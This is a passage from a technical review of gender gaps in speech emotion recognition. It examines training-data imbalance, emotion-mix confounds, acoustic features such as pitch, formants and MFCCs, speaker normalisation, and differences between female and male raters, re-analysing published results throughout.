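Balancing a test set by gender can make the training set less balanced. *Vocal Style Factorization for Effective Speaker Recognition in Affective Scenarios* (2023) describes a later release with 30 women and 30 men in the main test set, 22 of each in the validation set, and the remaining speech in the training set. Equal numbers make a test set better at measuring a gender gap. But if a corpus has 100 women and 200 men, and its makers reserve 50 of each for testing, women make up 33% of the corpus but only 25% of the speakers left for training.

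On the test set, Gorrostieta and colleagues' model reached a CCC of 0.684 for activation, but scored 0.234 lower for women than for men. They also split the activation scale at 3.5 into low and high and compared recall for women and men in each half. The recall gaps in the two halves added up to a much smaller −0.067, but the sum keeps their signs, so a gap in one half may have cancelled part of a gap in the other. Unlike the CCC, recall also doesn't depend on how far a prediction is from the rating when both fall in the same half.

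Gorrostieta and colleagues saw lower accuracy for women throughout their experiments, including many they did not publish. They suggest two likely causes, the small number of women in the training set and acoustic features that may suit lower voices better. They tested neither, which would have required training one model on equal numbers of women and men and another with different features. They also don't report how much the activation ratings varied within each gender, which by itself affects the CCC.

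Wagner and colleagues found much smaller activation gaps on a later release. Having more women in the training data may have helped, but the comparison is weak evidence for this because their models also had different features, a different architecture and different test speakers.

Mitra, Romana and colleagues at Apple (2025) reached a similar conclusion to the 2019 audit in *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers*. They trained a classifier on version 1.11 of MSP-Podcast and computed its average recall over six emotions separately for each speaker. They then counted the women and men for whom this recall exceeded 0.50 and 0.75.

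| Test set | Threshold | Women above it | Men above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast 1.11 | 0.50 | 45.8% | 50.4% |
| MSP-Podcast 1.11 | 0.75 | 2.7% | 7.1% |
| Apple's own conversations | 0.50 | 28.6% | 44.8% |
| Apple's own conversations | 0.75 | 7.1% | 13.8% |

Women do worse in every row. Mitra and colleagues write that the surplus of men in the training set "likely contributes", but they did not test this by training on a balanced set. Some of these differences are also based on very few people. The percentages for Apple's own recordings are consistent with 2 of 28 women and 8 of 58 men being above 0.75, so two more women above that threshold would have closed the gap.

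The final version of MSP-Podcast is closer to balance. Busso and colleagues list 1,013 women (46%) and 1,207 men among the identified training speakers. The clips may still be less balanced than the speakers, because some people talk far more than others. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (2026) selected speakers from the corpus with at least 100 usable utterances from two or more episodes, and found 62 men and 37 women. A model trained on this corpus may therefore learn the voices of a few dozen men very well, but those of fewer women.

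Combining corpora can also create an imbalance. The makers of Vokaturi, the detector that Ma and colleagues used, combined the balanced EmoDB with the all-male SAVEE.

### A different mix of emotions

In some acted corpora, a speaker's gender should not help predict the emotion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that in RAVDESS, EmoDB and SAVEE the same actors record every emotion. If each actor records each emotion equally often, women's and men's recordings have the same mix of emotions, however many actors of each gender there are.

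This only holds for the emotions the actors intended, and the mix can change when raters label what they hear. CREMA-D's actors all performed the same six emotions, but in the test set described earlier, raters heard sadness in 6.6% of the women's clips and 1.9% of the men's. A researcher who trains on the rater labels therefore gets a gender difference that the corpus's makers did not plan. In podcasts, nobody assigns the emotions, so the mix depends on who talks about what, which clips the makers select and what the raters hear.

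Lin and colleagues tested in *Emo-bias* whether such differences correlate with the gender gap. They averaged the soft labels of the women's clips and of the men's, then subtracted the men's average from the women's. In their four-emotion example, the women's average is 0.2 neutral, 0.3 anger, 0.4 sadness and 0.1 happiness, and the men's is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, so the differences are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and −0.2. They then correlated the differences with the F1 gaps for the same emotions. A high correlation means that the systems do better for women on the emotions that are more common among women.

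They did this for each of their 16 feature types on each of the six corpora. The fourth column of the table gives how large a single correlation must be for chance to produce one that large less than one time in twenty. This threshold is calculated from the number of emotions and is not in the paper.

| Corpus | Emotions | Correlations | Size needed | Systems reaching it (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
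| MSP-IMPROV | 4 | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.95 | 2 |
| CREMA-D | 6 | 0.62 to 0.96 | 0.81 | 4 |
| IEMOCAP | 9 | 0.41 to 0.94 | 0.67 | 8 |
| NNIME | 11 | 0.35 to 0.73 | 0.60 | 9 or 10 |
| BIIC-Podcast | 8 | 0.31 to 0.62 | 0.71 | 0 |
| MSP-Podcast | 8 | 0.22 to 0.48 | 0.71 | 0 |

Each correlation is calculated from only as many data points as the corpus has emotions, so the 1.00 on MSP-IMPROV comes from four points. None of the 32 correlations on the two podcast corpora is large enough on its own to rule out chance.

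Still, all 96 correlations are positive. The 16 systems for one corpus share training data and tend to have similar gaps, so it is safer to count six independent results, one per corpus. If emotion mix and gender gap were unrelated, all six would be positive about once in 64 times. There is probably a connection, but its strength is much less certain. With WavLM, differences in emotion mix account for 77% of the variation among the six gaps on CREMA-D and 16% among the eight on MSP-Podcast.

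Lin and colleagues conclude that the training data play "a pivotal role in exacerbating gender bias". A simpler explanation for at least part of the correlation is that F1 rises with the frequency of an emotion in the test clips, whatever the model learned in training. For corpora without a fixed test set, such as CREMA-D, Lin and colleagues computed the emotion mix on the whole dataset, including the test clips, so the same difference in emotion frequency between genders affects both variables in the correlation. This may be one reason the acted corpora show stronger correlations than MSP-Podcast, which has a separate training set. Using true positive rates instead of F1 would have avoided the problem.

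### Skewing the training set on purpose

In *EMO-Debias*, Lin and colleagues tested the effect of gender imbalance directly by changing the training data, rather than relying on correlation. They built training sets in which, for each emotion, one gender had 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 times as many clips as the other. In the unbalanced MSP-Podcast sets, men had more clips for anger, disgust, happiness and neutral speech, and women had more for contempt, fear, sadness and surprise. These imbalances were in the same direction as those the researchers had found in the corpus, but much larger. They left the test set unchanged.

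The table shows the results with WavLM. The gaps are root mean squares over all emotions, so they have no sign.

| Ratio | TPR gap, MSP-Podcast | F1 gap, MSP-Podcast | Macro-F1, MSP-Podcast | TPR gap, CREMA-D | F1 gap, CREMA-D | Macro-F1, CREMA-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 1:5 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 1:10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
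| 1:20 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| 1:40 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.64 |

The gap in true positive rates more than doubles on MSP-Podcast and triples on CREMA-D, and about two thirds of the increase comes before the ratio reaches 1:10. This is good evidence that the composition of the training set can cause a gender gap. Meanwhile macro-F1 on MSP-Podcast hardly moves and is even slightly higher at 1:40 than at 1:1. A developer who watched only that score would have no reason to suspect anything. (The share of correct yes-or-no decisions does fall, from 0.75 to 0.72.)

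Some gap remains at 1:1, where women and men have equal numbers of clips for every emotion. Part of it must be chance, because a root mean square cannot be negative and some test groups are tiny. One CREMA-D test set has only seven sad clips from men, so a single clip changes men's true positive rate for sadness by 14 points. The rest of the gap would have to come from something other than the number of clips.

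What the experiment cannot show is which imbalance did the damage. Lin and colleagues give the number of clips at 1:20, and from these one can work out how the emotions were distributed:

| Emotion | Training, women | Training, men | Test, women | Test, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 167 (3.8%) | 3,357 (13.6%) | 15.3% | 15.2% |
| Contempt | 296 (6.8%) | 14 (0.1%) | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Disgust | 11 (0.3%) | 235 (1.0%) | 1.0% | 0.9% |
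| Fear | 218 (5.0%) | 10 (under 0.1%) | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Happiness | 357 (8.2%) | 7,142 (29.0%) | 33.2% | 28.6% |
| Neutral | 688 (15.8%) | 13,771 (55.8%) | 38.0% | 43.5% |
| Sadness | 2,051 (47.0%) | 102 (0.4%) | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| Surprise | 576 (13.2%) | 28 (0.1%) | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| All | 4,364 | 24,659 | 17,748 clips | 16,125 clips |

The training set has about 5.7 men's clips for every women's clip, because the emotions with more men's clips are also the common ones. Almost half of the women's clips are sad, compared with one in 240 of the men's, while in the test set sadness makes up about 7% for both. A model that misses sad men in the test may have had too few examples to learn from, since the training set has only 102 clips of sad men. Or it may have learned that a male voice is strong evidence against sadness. Both explanations predict the same error, and each step from 1:1 to 1:40 strengthens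 both causes.

The formula from the start of this section shows how strong the clue is. At 1:20, the women have about three sad clips for every neutral one, and the men have one sad clip for every 135 neutral ones. A model that used this clue fully would need evidence of sadness about 400 times stronger from a man than from a woman to choose sadness over neutral speech. The 400 is 20 × 20, because the ratio applies once to the sad clips and once, inverted, to the neutral ones. The same factor is 25 at 1:5 and 1,600 at 1:40. Lin and colleagues gave rare emotions more weight in training, but this doesn't weaken the clue, because the weights are the same for both genders.

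Even the mildest skew in the experiment is well beyond what two real corpora contain. The same factor is 1.1 in the MSP-Podcast test set, which was not deliberately skewed, and just under 5 in the CREMA-D test set with seven men labelled sad. Lin and colleagues chose such ratios partly as a stress test and partly because collections made for other purposes can be very lopsided. For example, an early English version of Common Voice had more than nine men for every woman. They acknowledge that their simulated conditions may not reflect real data.

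One result hints that the emotion mix matters. If a model makes more mistakes of both kinds for one gender, its true positive rate for that gender falls and its false positive rate rises, and both changes lower F1. If it uses gender as a clue to emotion, the two rates rise or fall together, and their effects on F1 partly cancel. On MSP-Podcast, the gap in true positive rates grew by 0.13 between 1:1 and 1:40 and the gap in false positive rates by 0.12, but the F1 gap grew by only 0.05. This looks more like the model using gender as a clue than like the effect of too few examples. Confirming this would require the signed gaps for each emotion, but the root mean square removes the signs.

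### Changing only one of them

Emotion recognition experiments that vary the numbers of women and men while keeping the mix of emotions the same, or the reverse, are hard to find. The closest experiment comes from speech recognition, where there are no emotion labels that gender could help predict. In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) made eleven training sets from recordings of people reading books aloud. Each set had 2,671 files, and the share of women rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They used each set to train Whisper small, a pretrained speech recogniser, a little further. They measured the word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the system gets wrong, for 17 women and 16 men. The table gives every second step.

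| Women in the training set | Error rate, women | Error rate, men |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.69 | 9.07 |
| 0% | 8.48 | 8.42 |
| 20% | 8.02 | 8.48 |
| 40% | 9.11 | 8.33 |
| 60% | 9.07 | 9.16 |
| 80% | 9.59 | 10.23 |
| 100% | 7.62 | 9.51 |

Before the extra training, Whisper made clearly more errors for women than for men. Further training on men alone almost removed the difference, although one would expect it to widen the gap. The error rate for women did not fall steadily as their share grew, and it was higher at 80% women than at 0%. The error rate for men tended to rise as their share shrank. The error rate for all speakers together was lowest at 70% women, and ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that equal numbers are not automatically best. They checked whether the texts in some sets were harder or less similar to the test texts, and found no real difference. They suspect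 that the range of pitch in each set matters more.

With only one result for each training set and 33 test speakers, much of the variation may be noise, including the "best" share of 70%. Whisper had also already been trained on 680,000 hours of speech, so a few thousand files could only adjust the existing model. The number of recordings from each gender may well matter more for a network trained from scratch, like the one in the 2019 audit. But most emotion systems now start from a pretrained model, and for them the result is a reason to doubt that adding women's clips alone will close a gap.

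Ogunnubi and colleagues' study of emotion recognition on CREMA-D points the same way and comes close to ruling out both imbalances, though it was not a proper experiment on the question. If they used the intended emotions as labels, as their description suggests, women and men had nearly the same mix of emotions, and there were only slightly more men than women. They suggest that this surplus of men may be why errors were larger for women on four of the six emotions, but they did not test this. The largest difference by far was for happiness, where errors were larger for men, even though they were in the majority. Neither a shortage of men nor a shortage of happy men can explain that. Ogunnubi and colleagues suspect the pretrained representations, but the actors' voices or the ways they performed happiness could also be responsible.

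A direct test would not need new recordings. One could draw three training sets of the same size from MSP-Podcast, with the same overall share of sadness, as in this sketch:

| Training set | Women's clips | Of these, sad | Men's clips | Of these, sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 4,364 | 7% | 4,364 | 7% |
| Only the head count differs | 1,312 | 7% | 7,416 | 7% |
| Only the emotion mix differs | 4,364 | 13.5% | 4,364 | 0.5% |

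The second set has the same share of women as *EMO-Debias* at 1:20. If the gap for sadness grew only in the third set, balancing the number of women and men would help little unless developers also balanced the emotions within each gender.

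## How women's and men's voices differ and what acoustic features do with the difference

Even in a training set with equal numbers of women and men and the same mix of emotions for both, women's and men's voices would still differ. Acoustic features may capture one group's voices better than the other's, or they may fail to distinguish a trait of the voice from a sign of emotion.

### Pitch and formants

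According to source-filter theory, summarised in *Rethinking the frequency code*, people produce speech in two stages. First, the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate and make a buzz. The vocal tract (the throat and mouth) then strengthens some frequencies of the buzz and weakens others.

The rate at which the vocal folds vibrate is the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. The sound they produce also contains harmonics, which are whole-number multiples of that frequency, so a voice at 120 Hz has harmonics including 240 Hz and 360 Hz. The frequencies that the vocal tract strengthens are called formants. Speakers shift them by moving the tongue, which makes "ee" sound different from "ah".

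Women's vocal folds are about 0.8 times as long as men's, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *A Deep Learning Method Using Gender-Specific Features for Emotion Recognition*, and shorter folds vibrate faster. A speaker's average pitch is typically about 85 to 155 Hz for men and 165 to 255 Hz for women, but men's and women's pitch at single moments of speech overlaps much more than these averages do. *The German hearing in noise test with a female talker* compares one woman and one man reading test sentences. Her pitch averaged 179 Hz and ranged from 125 to 245 Hz, while his averaged 105 Hz and ranged from 80 to 143 Hz.

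Women also have shorter vocal tracts, at about 15 cm against 18 cm in men. For a simple tube, length determines how far apart the formants are:

formant spacing = speed of sound / (2 × vocal tract length)

*Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* uses this formula in reverse to estimate vocal tract lengths of 14.95 cm for women and 17.71 cm for men from their formants. With sound travelling at 35,000 cm per second, these lengths give the following values for a neutral vowel.

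| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch (example) | 120 Hz | 210 Hz |
| Formant spacing | 988 Hz | 1,171 Hz |
| First formant | 494 Hz | 585 Hz |
| Second formant | 1,482 Hz | 1,756 Hz |
| Third formant | 2,470 Hz | 2,926 Hz |
| Fourth formant | 3,458 Hz | 4,097 Hz |

The woman's formants are 18% higher than the man's, but her pitch is 75% higher. Pitch also varies far more within one speaker. *Development of voice perception is dissociated across gender cues in school-age children* notes that speakers can alter their vocal tract length only slightly. Formant spacing is therefore a strong clue to who is speaking, while pitch depends on both the speaker and how they are speaking at that moment.

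### Two explanations for a high pitch

People tend to raise their pitch when they are excited or angry. A clip at 180 Hz may therefore come from an agitated man or a calm woman. If a model's only input were pitch, and higher pitch was correlated with higher activation in its training data, it would tend to rate women as too energetic and men as too calm.

Derington and colleagues tested for this shortcut by grouping the speakers in an MSP-Podcast test set by average pitch: up to 145 Hz, above 145 and up to 190 Hz, and above 190 Hz. They compared each group's scores with those for the whole test set. None of their eleven models failed the pitch test completely. According to audEERING's *Fairness pitch* page, one model passed 26 of 27 checks. Compared with the whole test set, its precision for happiness was 0.04 lower for high-pitched speakers and 0.03 higher for low-pitched speakers. Its precision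 for neutral speech was 0.07 higher for high-pitched speakers and 0.01 lower for low-pitched speakers.

These differences are small, but the test is lenient, since a model fails only if a group's recall for an emotion differs from the overall figure by more than 0.225. Derington and colleagues also excluded clips with an average pitch above 350 Hz, because pitch trackers often make mistakes there. The measured pitch may have been correct for some of those clips, and an excited woman reaches 350 Hz more easily than an excited man.

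Average predictions give more reason for concern. Chou, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *An Inter-Speaker Fairness-Aware Speech Emotion Regression Framework*, trained a model on MSP-Podcast with HuBERT features and put all ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. Women's and men's average activation differed by 0.026 in the raters' labels for the test clips and by 0.061 in the model's predictions. For dominance, the difference was 0.006 in the labels and 0.023 in the predictions.

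A pitch shortcut would produce this result, but Chou and colleagues' measure ignores the direction of a difference, so we can't be certain that the model overrated the women. The model also exaggerated differences between individual speakers, which for activation measured 0.25 in the labels and 0.34 in the predictions, far larger than any difference between the genders.

### How a computer turns sound into MFCCs

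Many emotion systems have used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) instead of pitch itself. These describe the broad shape of the spectrum, meaning how much energy a sound has at each frequency. Gorrostieta and colleagues computed them from audio with 8,000 samples per second, which can hold frequencies up to 4,000 Hz. The steps were roughly these:

1. Cut the audio into 40-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 16 milliseconds, and fade each window in and out at its edges.
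2. Use a Fourier transform to find how strong each frequency is within the window.
3. Add up the energy in 40 overlapping triangular filters. The filters are evenly spaced on the mel scale, which follows human hearing, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. A common formula is mel = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700), where f is the frequency in Hz.
4. Take the logarithm of each filter's energy, since people hear loudness roughly in ratios.
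5. Describe the 40 values as a sum of waves, using a discrete cosine transform:

   cₙ = Σ log(Eₖ) × cos(πn(k − ½)/40), summed over k = 1 to 40

6. Keep c₁ to c₂₄. Gorrostieta and colleagues dropped c₀, which mostly reflects overall loudness.

Eₖ is the energy in filter k. Coefficients with a small n capture gradual changes across the spectrum, such as more energy at low frequencies than at high ones, while those with a large n capture fine ripples.

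### Do MFCCs suit low voices better?

Gorrostieta and colleagues write that engineers developed early methods of speech analysis mainly on low male voices, and that higher voices have harmonics that are further apart. They offer this as one possible reason their model did worse for women.

A voice at 120 Hz has eight harmonics below 1,000 Hz, and a voice at 210 Hz has four. If the 40 filters cover 0 to 4,000 Hz, 19 of them peak below 1,000 Hz, and these are only about 70 to 160 Hz wide. Four of the 19 contain no harmonic of the lower voice, and ten contain no harmonic of the higher voice. For example, the filter from 315 to 414 Hz peaks almost exactly at the lower voice's 360 Hz harmonic, while the higher voice's nearest harmonics, at 210 and 420 Hz, fall outside it. The filter still picks up some of the higher voice's energy, because a 40-millisecond window spreads each harmonic by about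 50 Hz in both directions.

The cosine transform smooths out part of this pattern. Coefficient cₙ describes a wave that repeats every 80/n filters, so 24 coefficients can represent ripples down to about 3.3 filters long. Most of the lower voice's ripple disappears because its harmonics are less than three filters apart. The higher voice's first four harmonics are 4.5, 3.7 and 3.2 filters apart, so the coefficients still capture some of their ripple. The higher voice's MFCCs therefore change somewhat when its pitch changes, even if the mouth stays in the same position. Keeping only 13 coefficients would remove most of the ripple from both voices.

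Telephone-quality audio cuts off frequencies above 4,000 Hz. In the idealised vowel above, this leaves four of the man's formants but only three of the woman's, because her fourth is just above the limit.

MFCCs represent women's and men's voices differently, but this does not necessarily make emotion harder to recognise in women. In speech recognition, a trace of pitch in the features is mostly a nuisance, at least in languages where pitch does not distinguish words. But pitch is useful for recognising emotion, and this trace might even help with higher voices.

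No study seems to have tested the hypothesis directly for emotion recognition. Some results fit it. Wagner and colleagues found that a network without pretraining did slightly better for men on average, while their pretrained models did slightly better for women. But pretraining changes much more than the features. A direct test would train the same network on the same clips several times, changing only the filter width or the number of coefficients, and compare the gender gaps.

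### Measuring each speaker against themselves

One way to keep a speaker's usual voice from looking like emotion is to normalise each feature by speaker:

normalised value = (value − speaker's mean) / speaker's standard deviation

Suppose a woman's pitch averages 210 Hz with a standard deviation of 30 Hz, and a man's averages 120 Hz with a standard deviation of 17 Hz. If both raise their pitch by a quarter, hers rises by 52.5 Hz and his by 30 Hz. Normalising by each speaker's mean and standard deviation gives both a value of about 1.8. Formants can be treated similarly. *Sensorimotor adaptation of speech depends on the direction of auditory feedback alteration* divides each formant by the speaker's average formant spacing. This would convert the first formants in the table, 494 and 585 Hz, to 0.5 for both speakers.

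Gorrostieta and colleagues also normalised their features, but they used one mean and one standard deviation for the whole training set, which preserves the differences between speakers. It also puts the zero point close to the men's average, because only 18% of the training clips came from women. For example, if a feature averaged 0 for men and 1 for women, the overall mean would be 0.18, and the women's average would be more than four times as far from it as the men's.

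Speaker normalisation can remove emotion along with the speaker's usual voice. If a caller is furious throughout a call, anger raises their average pitch, and subtracting that average makes the call look neutral. If the women in a corpus are sad more often than the men, normalisation also removes some of that real difference.

Busso, Mariooryad and colleagues (2013), in *Iterative Feature Normalization Scheme for Automatic Emotion Detection from Speech*, try to avoid this by measuring each speaker's baseline only on neutral speech. Their system estimates which of the speaker's clips are neutral, normalises all the clips by those, and repeats both steps until the labels settle. This needs no emotion labels for the new speaker, but it does need several clips from the same person, some of them neutral, so it doesn't suit a system that receives only one sentence from an unknown speaker.

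Most work on speaker normalisation aims to improve overall accuracy. For example, *Factor Analysis Based Speaker Normalisation for Continuous Emotion Prediction* (Dang, Sethu and Ambikairajah, 2016) extended it to predictions of activation and valence because differences between speakers interfere with these predictions. A separate test, training the same model with and without normalisation, could show whether it narrows the gender gap.

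### Do women and men express emotion differently?

Normalisation assumes that women and men start from different baselines but change their voices in the same way. In *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*, Major and Chatterjee found that this is only partly true of the actors in RAVDESS. They measured each actor's pitch, loudness and duration relative to that actor's neutral speech. They expected this to remove any effect of sex, but some effects remained.

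The effect of emotion on average pitch differed between women and men. Calculated from the published F statistics, the partial eta squared for this interaction (the share of variation it explains once the other effects are set aside) is 0.42 for emotions performed at normal intensity and 0.54 for strong ones. Both figures are probably too high because there were only 12 actors of each sex. The corresponding figure for how much loudness varied within a clip is only 0.02.

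In strong emotions, the men varied their pitch more in anger than in fear, while the women showed no clear difference between the two. The men also varied their loudness more than the women did when angry. Emotion changed how long the sentences lasted, but there was no clear sign that the effect differed between women and men.

The finding that women had a higher normalised pitch than men in every emotion, including calm, is hard to believe. At normal intensity the difference works out at about 4.7 standard deviations, roughly what one would expect from raw pitch, so the normalisation may not have removed the ordinary difference between the actors' voices. The interaction between sex and emotion is safer evidence, because a constant error for each actor cancels out when one compares that actor's emotions with each other.

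*Affective Voice Interaction and Artificial Intelligence* describes a study of 31 women and 31 men who spoke in nine emotional states. The women took 0.02 to 0.05 seconds longer per word than the men in every state. Emotion changed both groups' speaking rates by nearly the same amount, so a different baseline explains nearly all of the difference between them. Boredom, for example, added 0.23 seconds per word for women and 0.22 for men, compared with neutral speech.

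Where expression does differ, there are at least three possible reasons:

- **Biology.** The sizes of the vocal folds and vocal tract limit the sounds a person can make. Girls and boys have largely overlapping pitch until about the age of 12, so most of the adult difference in pitch comes with physical development.
- **Social habit.** People can adjust their voices to make an impression. In *Volitional exaggeration of body size through fundamental and formant frequency modulation*, speakers lowered their pitch and formants when asked to sound large and raised them when asked to sound small. Men changed their apparent vocal tract length more than women did. Similar adjustments could become habits that differ by gender.
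- **Acting conventions.** Actors may fall back on stereotypes of how an angry man or woman sounds. Major and Chatterjee suggest that the varied loudness of the men's anger may be a stylistic choice.

Recordings from RAVDESS can't show how much of the difference between women's and men's voices comes from biology, habit or acting conventions, because every speaker in it is an actor. Recording the same people both acting an emotion and talking about something that provokes it would help isolate the effect of acting conventions. Separating biology from habit is harder, since nearly everyone grows up with both.

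### Separate features and models for each gender

If women and men express emotion differently, separate models might recognise it better. In *Improving Automatic Emotion Recognition from Speech via Gender Differentiaion*, Vogt and André (2006) used a gender detector to route each clip to one of two emotion classifiers, one for women and one for men. This improved recognition by 2 to 4%.

Zhang and colleagues later reported larger gains. They tested acoustic features one at a time, chose a set for each gender and trained separate networks. They used RAVDESS and the Mandarin corpus CASIA, which has 1,200 clips from two women and two men.

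| Corpus and network | One model for all | Separate models | Gap between separate models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS, convolutional | 75.0% | 84.7% | −1.4 |
| RAVDESS, recurrent | 72.9% | 78.1% | −3.5 |
| CASIA, convolutional | 80.1% | 87.9% | −5.8 |
| CASIA, recurrent | 80.0% | 85.4% | −9.2 |

All four gaps favour men. But Zhang and colleagues do not report the mixed model's results separately for women and men, so readers cannot tell whether splitting the model widened or narrowed the gap.

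The gains may also come from recognising individual voices. Zhang and colleagues split the clips into five parts and tested on each in turn, but they do not say that they kept each actor's clips in a single part. This would have been impossible with CASIA, because its four speakers cannot fill five parts without at least one of them appearing in both training and testing. The women's model for CASIA had only two voices to learn, and at least one of them was also in the test clips.

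The features chosen for women and men are more similar than they look in separate lists. The same three MFCC measures rank highest for both, in a different order. The men's list has sound pressure level where the women's has short-time energy, but both measure how strong the sound is. Shimmer, a measure of roughness, is only on the men's list. This is more plausibly a real difference, but two dozen actors are too few to establish it.

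The direction of the gap also varies between methods. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier system by Kanwal and Asghar that scored 91.1% for women and 75.5% for men on the same corpus, RAVDESS. Results like these reflect the features, the classifier and the way the clips were split more than whose emotions are easier to hear.

Two further studies used a search algorithm to select different acoustic features for women and men. Yue, Hu and Zhu (2024), in *Gender-Driven English Speech Emotion Recognition with Genetic Algorithm*, tested this on four English corpora and improved accuracy over two existing methods by 10% on one corpus, 3% on another and 2% on RAVDESS. On CREMA-D, which has by far the most speakers of the four, one of the existing methods did better. A month later they published a similar system with another search algorithm, in *Advanced differential evolution for gender-aware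 English speech emotion recognition*. In both studies, the features selected for women and men differed mainly in the MFCCs.

That is consistent with MFCCs representing the two kinds of voice differently, but the design allows other explanations. The gender-specific systems also used a different search method from their competitors, which may explain most of the gains. One of the corpora is a single session of IEMOCAP, with one woman and one man, so its "female" model is a model of one actress. The 10% gain came from EmergencyCalls, which has 338 recordings by 18 speakers plus copies of some recordings at a different pitch. Unless the researchers kept each copy in the same set as its original, a model could have been trained on one and tested on the other.

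Accuracy on acted speech is also a poor predictor of accuracy on natural speech. Kockmann (2011) cites accuracies above 80% on acted recordings and below 40% on spontaneous ones. A convincing case for separate models for women and men would need a large corpus of natural speech, different speakers in training and testing, and a comparison with a model trained on both genders that has the same size and the same choice of features.

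### Changing the voice but not the performance

In ordinary recordings, a woman's voice comes with a woman's way of expressing emotion, so a gender gap could come from either. Software can separate them by altering the voice in a finished recording. The words, the timing and the rise and fall of the pitch stay the same, and so does the label. For a woman's clip, the example voices used earlier would give these versions:

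| Version | Pitch multiplied by | Formants multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Control, processed but not shifted | 1 | 1 |
| Lower pitch | 0.57 | 1 |
| Longer vocal tract | 1 | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.57 | 0.84 |

Men's clips would get the opposite changes. The control would show whether the processing itself causes errors. If a system recognised happiness in the control but not in the version with lower pitch, pitch would be the cause. If the gap between women's and men's clips remained after both changes, the cause would have to be the performances, the labels or some other property of the voices.

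No published study seems to have run this full test on speech emotion recognition. The nearest work is on speech recognition, where *No Pitch Left Behind* (2023) manipulated pitch to compensate for the shortage of women's voices in training data. This changes the training data but does not test a finished system on matched clips. For emotion recognition, *CO-VADA* (2025) similarly used voice conversion to make training data more varied, and the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.278 to 0.240.

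Derington and colleagues point out that a pitch shift can also change the emotion people hear. Raters would therefore have to judge the altered clips as well. If they also heard less happiness in the lowered voice, a system that detected less happiness would match human judgement, and the original label would no longer be a fair standard for that clip.

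## Whether women and men hear emotion differently when they annotate

A gender gap can also come from the labels if raters hear emotion differently in women's and men's voices, or if female and male raters disagree.

### Three patterns of ratings

Suppose the women and men in a corpus speak with the same average activation, 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raters of one gender might give every speaker higher scores, which is a rater effect. Raters of both genders might give women higher scores than men, which is a speaker effect. Rater gender and speaker gender could also interact, for example if raters gave higher scores to speakers of their own gender. The table shows how each pattern changes the labels when the distortion is 0.04.

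| | Rater effect: women's clips | Rater effect: men's clips | Speaker effect: women's clips | Speaker effect: men's clips | Interaction: women's clips | Interaction: men's clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female raters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Male raters | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Label if half the raters are women | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
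| Label if three quarters are women | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

However many of the raters are women, a difference between how women and men rate would by itself create a gap between the labels on women's and men's clips only if the two sets of clips went to different mixes of raters, which random assignment makes unlikely. The difference does add a little noise, since replacing one man with a woman on a panel of five raises the label by 0.008.

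A speaker effect becomes part of the labels. A system that can detect gender from the voice will learn to predict 0.04 more activation for women, and a test against the same raters' labels will count this as correct. A system that predicted 0.52 for everyone regardless of gender would look biased, because its predictions would be 0.02 below the labels for women and 0.02 above them for men.

This kind of interaction cancels out if half the raters are women, but not if the panel is unbalanced. Raters can also be less accurate for speakers of one gender without rating them higher or lower overall. The labels for that gender are then noisier, and a system will score worse on them even if it recognises emotion equally well in both genders.

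### Women's and men's ratings of the same clips

Memon, Dhamyal and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,880 women and 1,463 men through Amazon Mechanical Turk for the largest direct comparison, *Detecting gender differences in perception of emotion in crowdsourced data*. The raters heard clips of 3 to 10 seconds from American podcasts and from television news about the September 11 attacks. They rated each clip by moving a cursor over a button with a cartoon face, whose expression changed as the cursor moved. The cursor's horizontal position gave the valence, its vertical position the dominance, and its distance from the centre the arousal, each on a scale from −1 to 1.

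Memon and colleagues removed clips with fewer than five ratings or with raters of only one gender, as well as sessions in which a rater's answers never varied. This left 163,301 ratings of 17,600 clips. Because each rater had heard only some of the clips, they drew one woman's and one man's rating for every clip and subtracted his from hers. They then tested whether the average difference was further from zero than chance would explain:

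t = d̄ / √(σ_d²/N + M × σ_b²/N²)

Here d̄ is the average difference, N is the number of clips and σ_d² is the variance of the differences. The last term accounts for raters who appear in more than one pair. If a man who rates everything high appears in 50 pairs, he lowers all 50 differences, so they are not independent evidence about men. The variance between raters' personal averages, σ_b², measures how strong such habits are, and M measures how often raters recur.

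The table gives the t values. All the differences are positive, which means that women gave higher ratings.

| Speakers | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.77 | 7.73 | 6.33 |
| Female | 1.88 | 2.60 | 2.87 |
| Male | 2.31 | 5.80 | 5.93 |

For all speakers together, chance would produce differences this large less than one time in a thousand. But a t value grows with the number of clips, so it does not measure the size of a difference by itself. With 17,600 clips, a t of 7.73 could come from a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations, or somewhat more depending on the correction for repeated raters. Memon and colleagues do not report how many points apart the ratings were.

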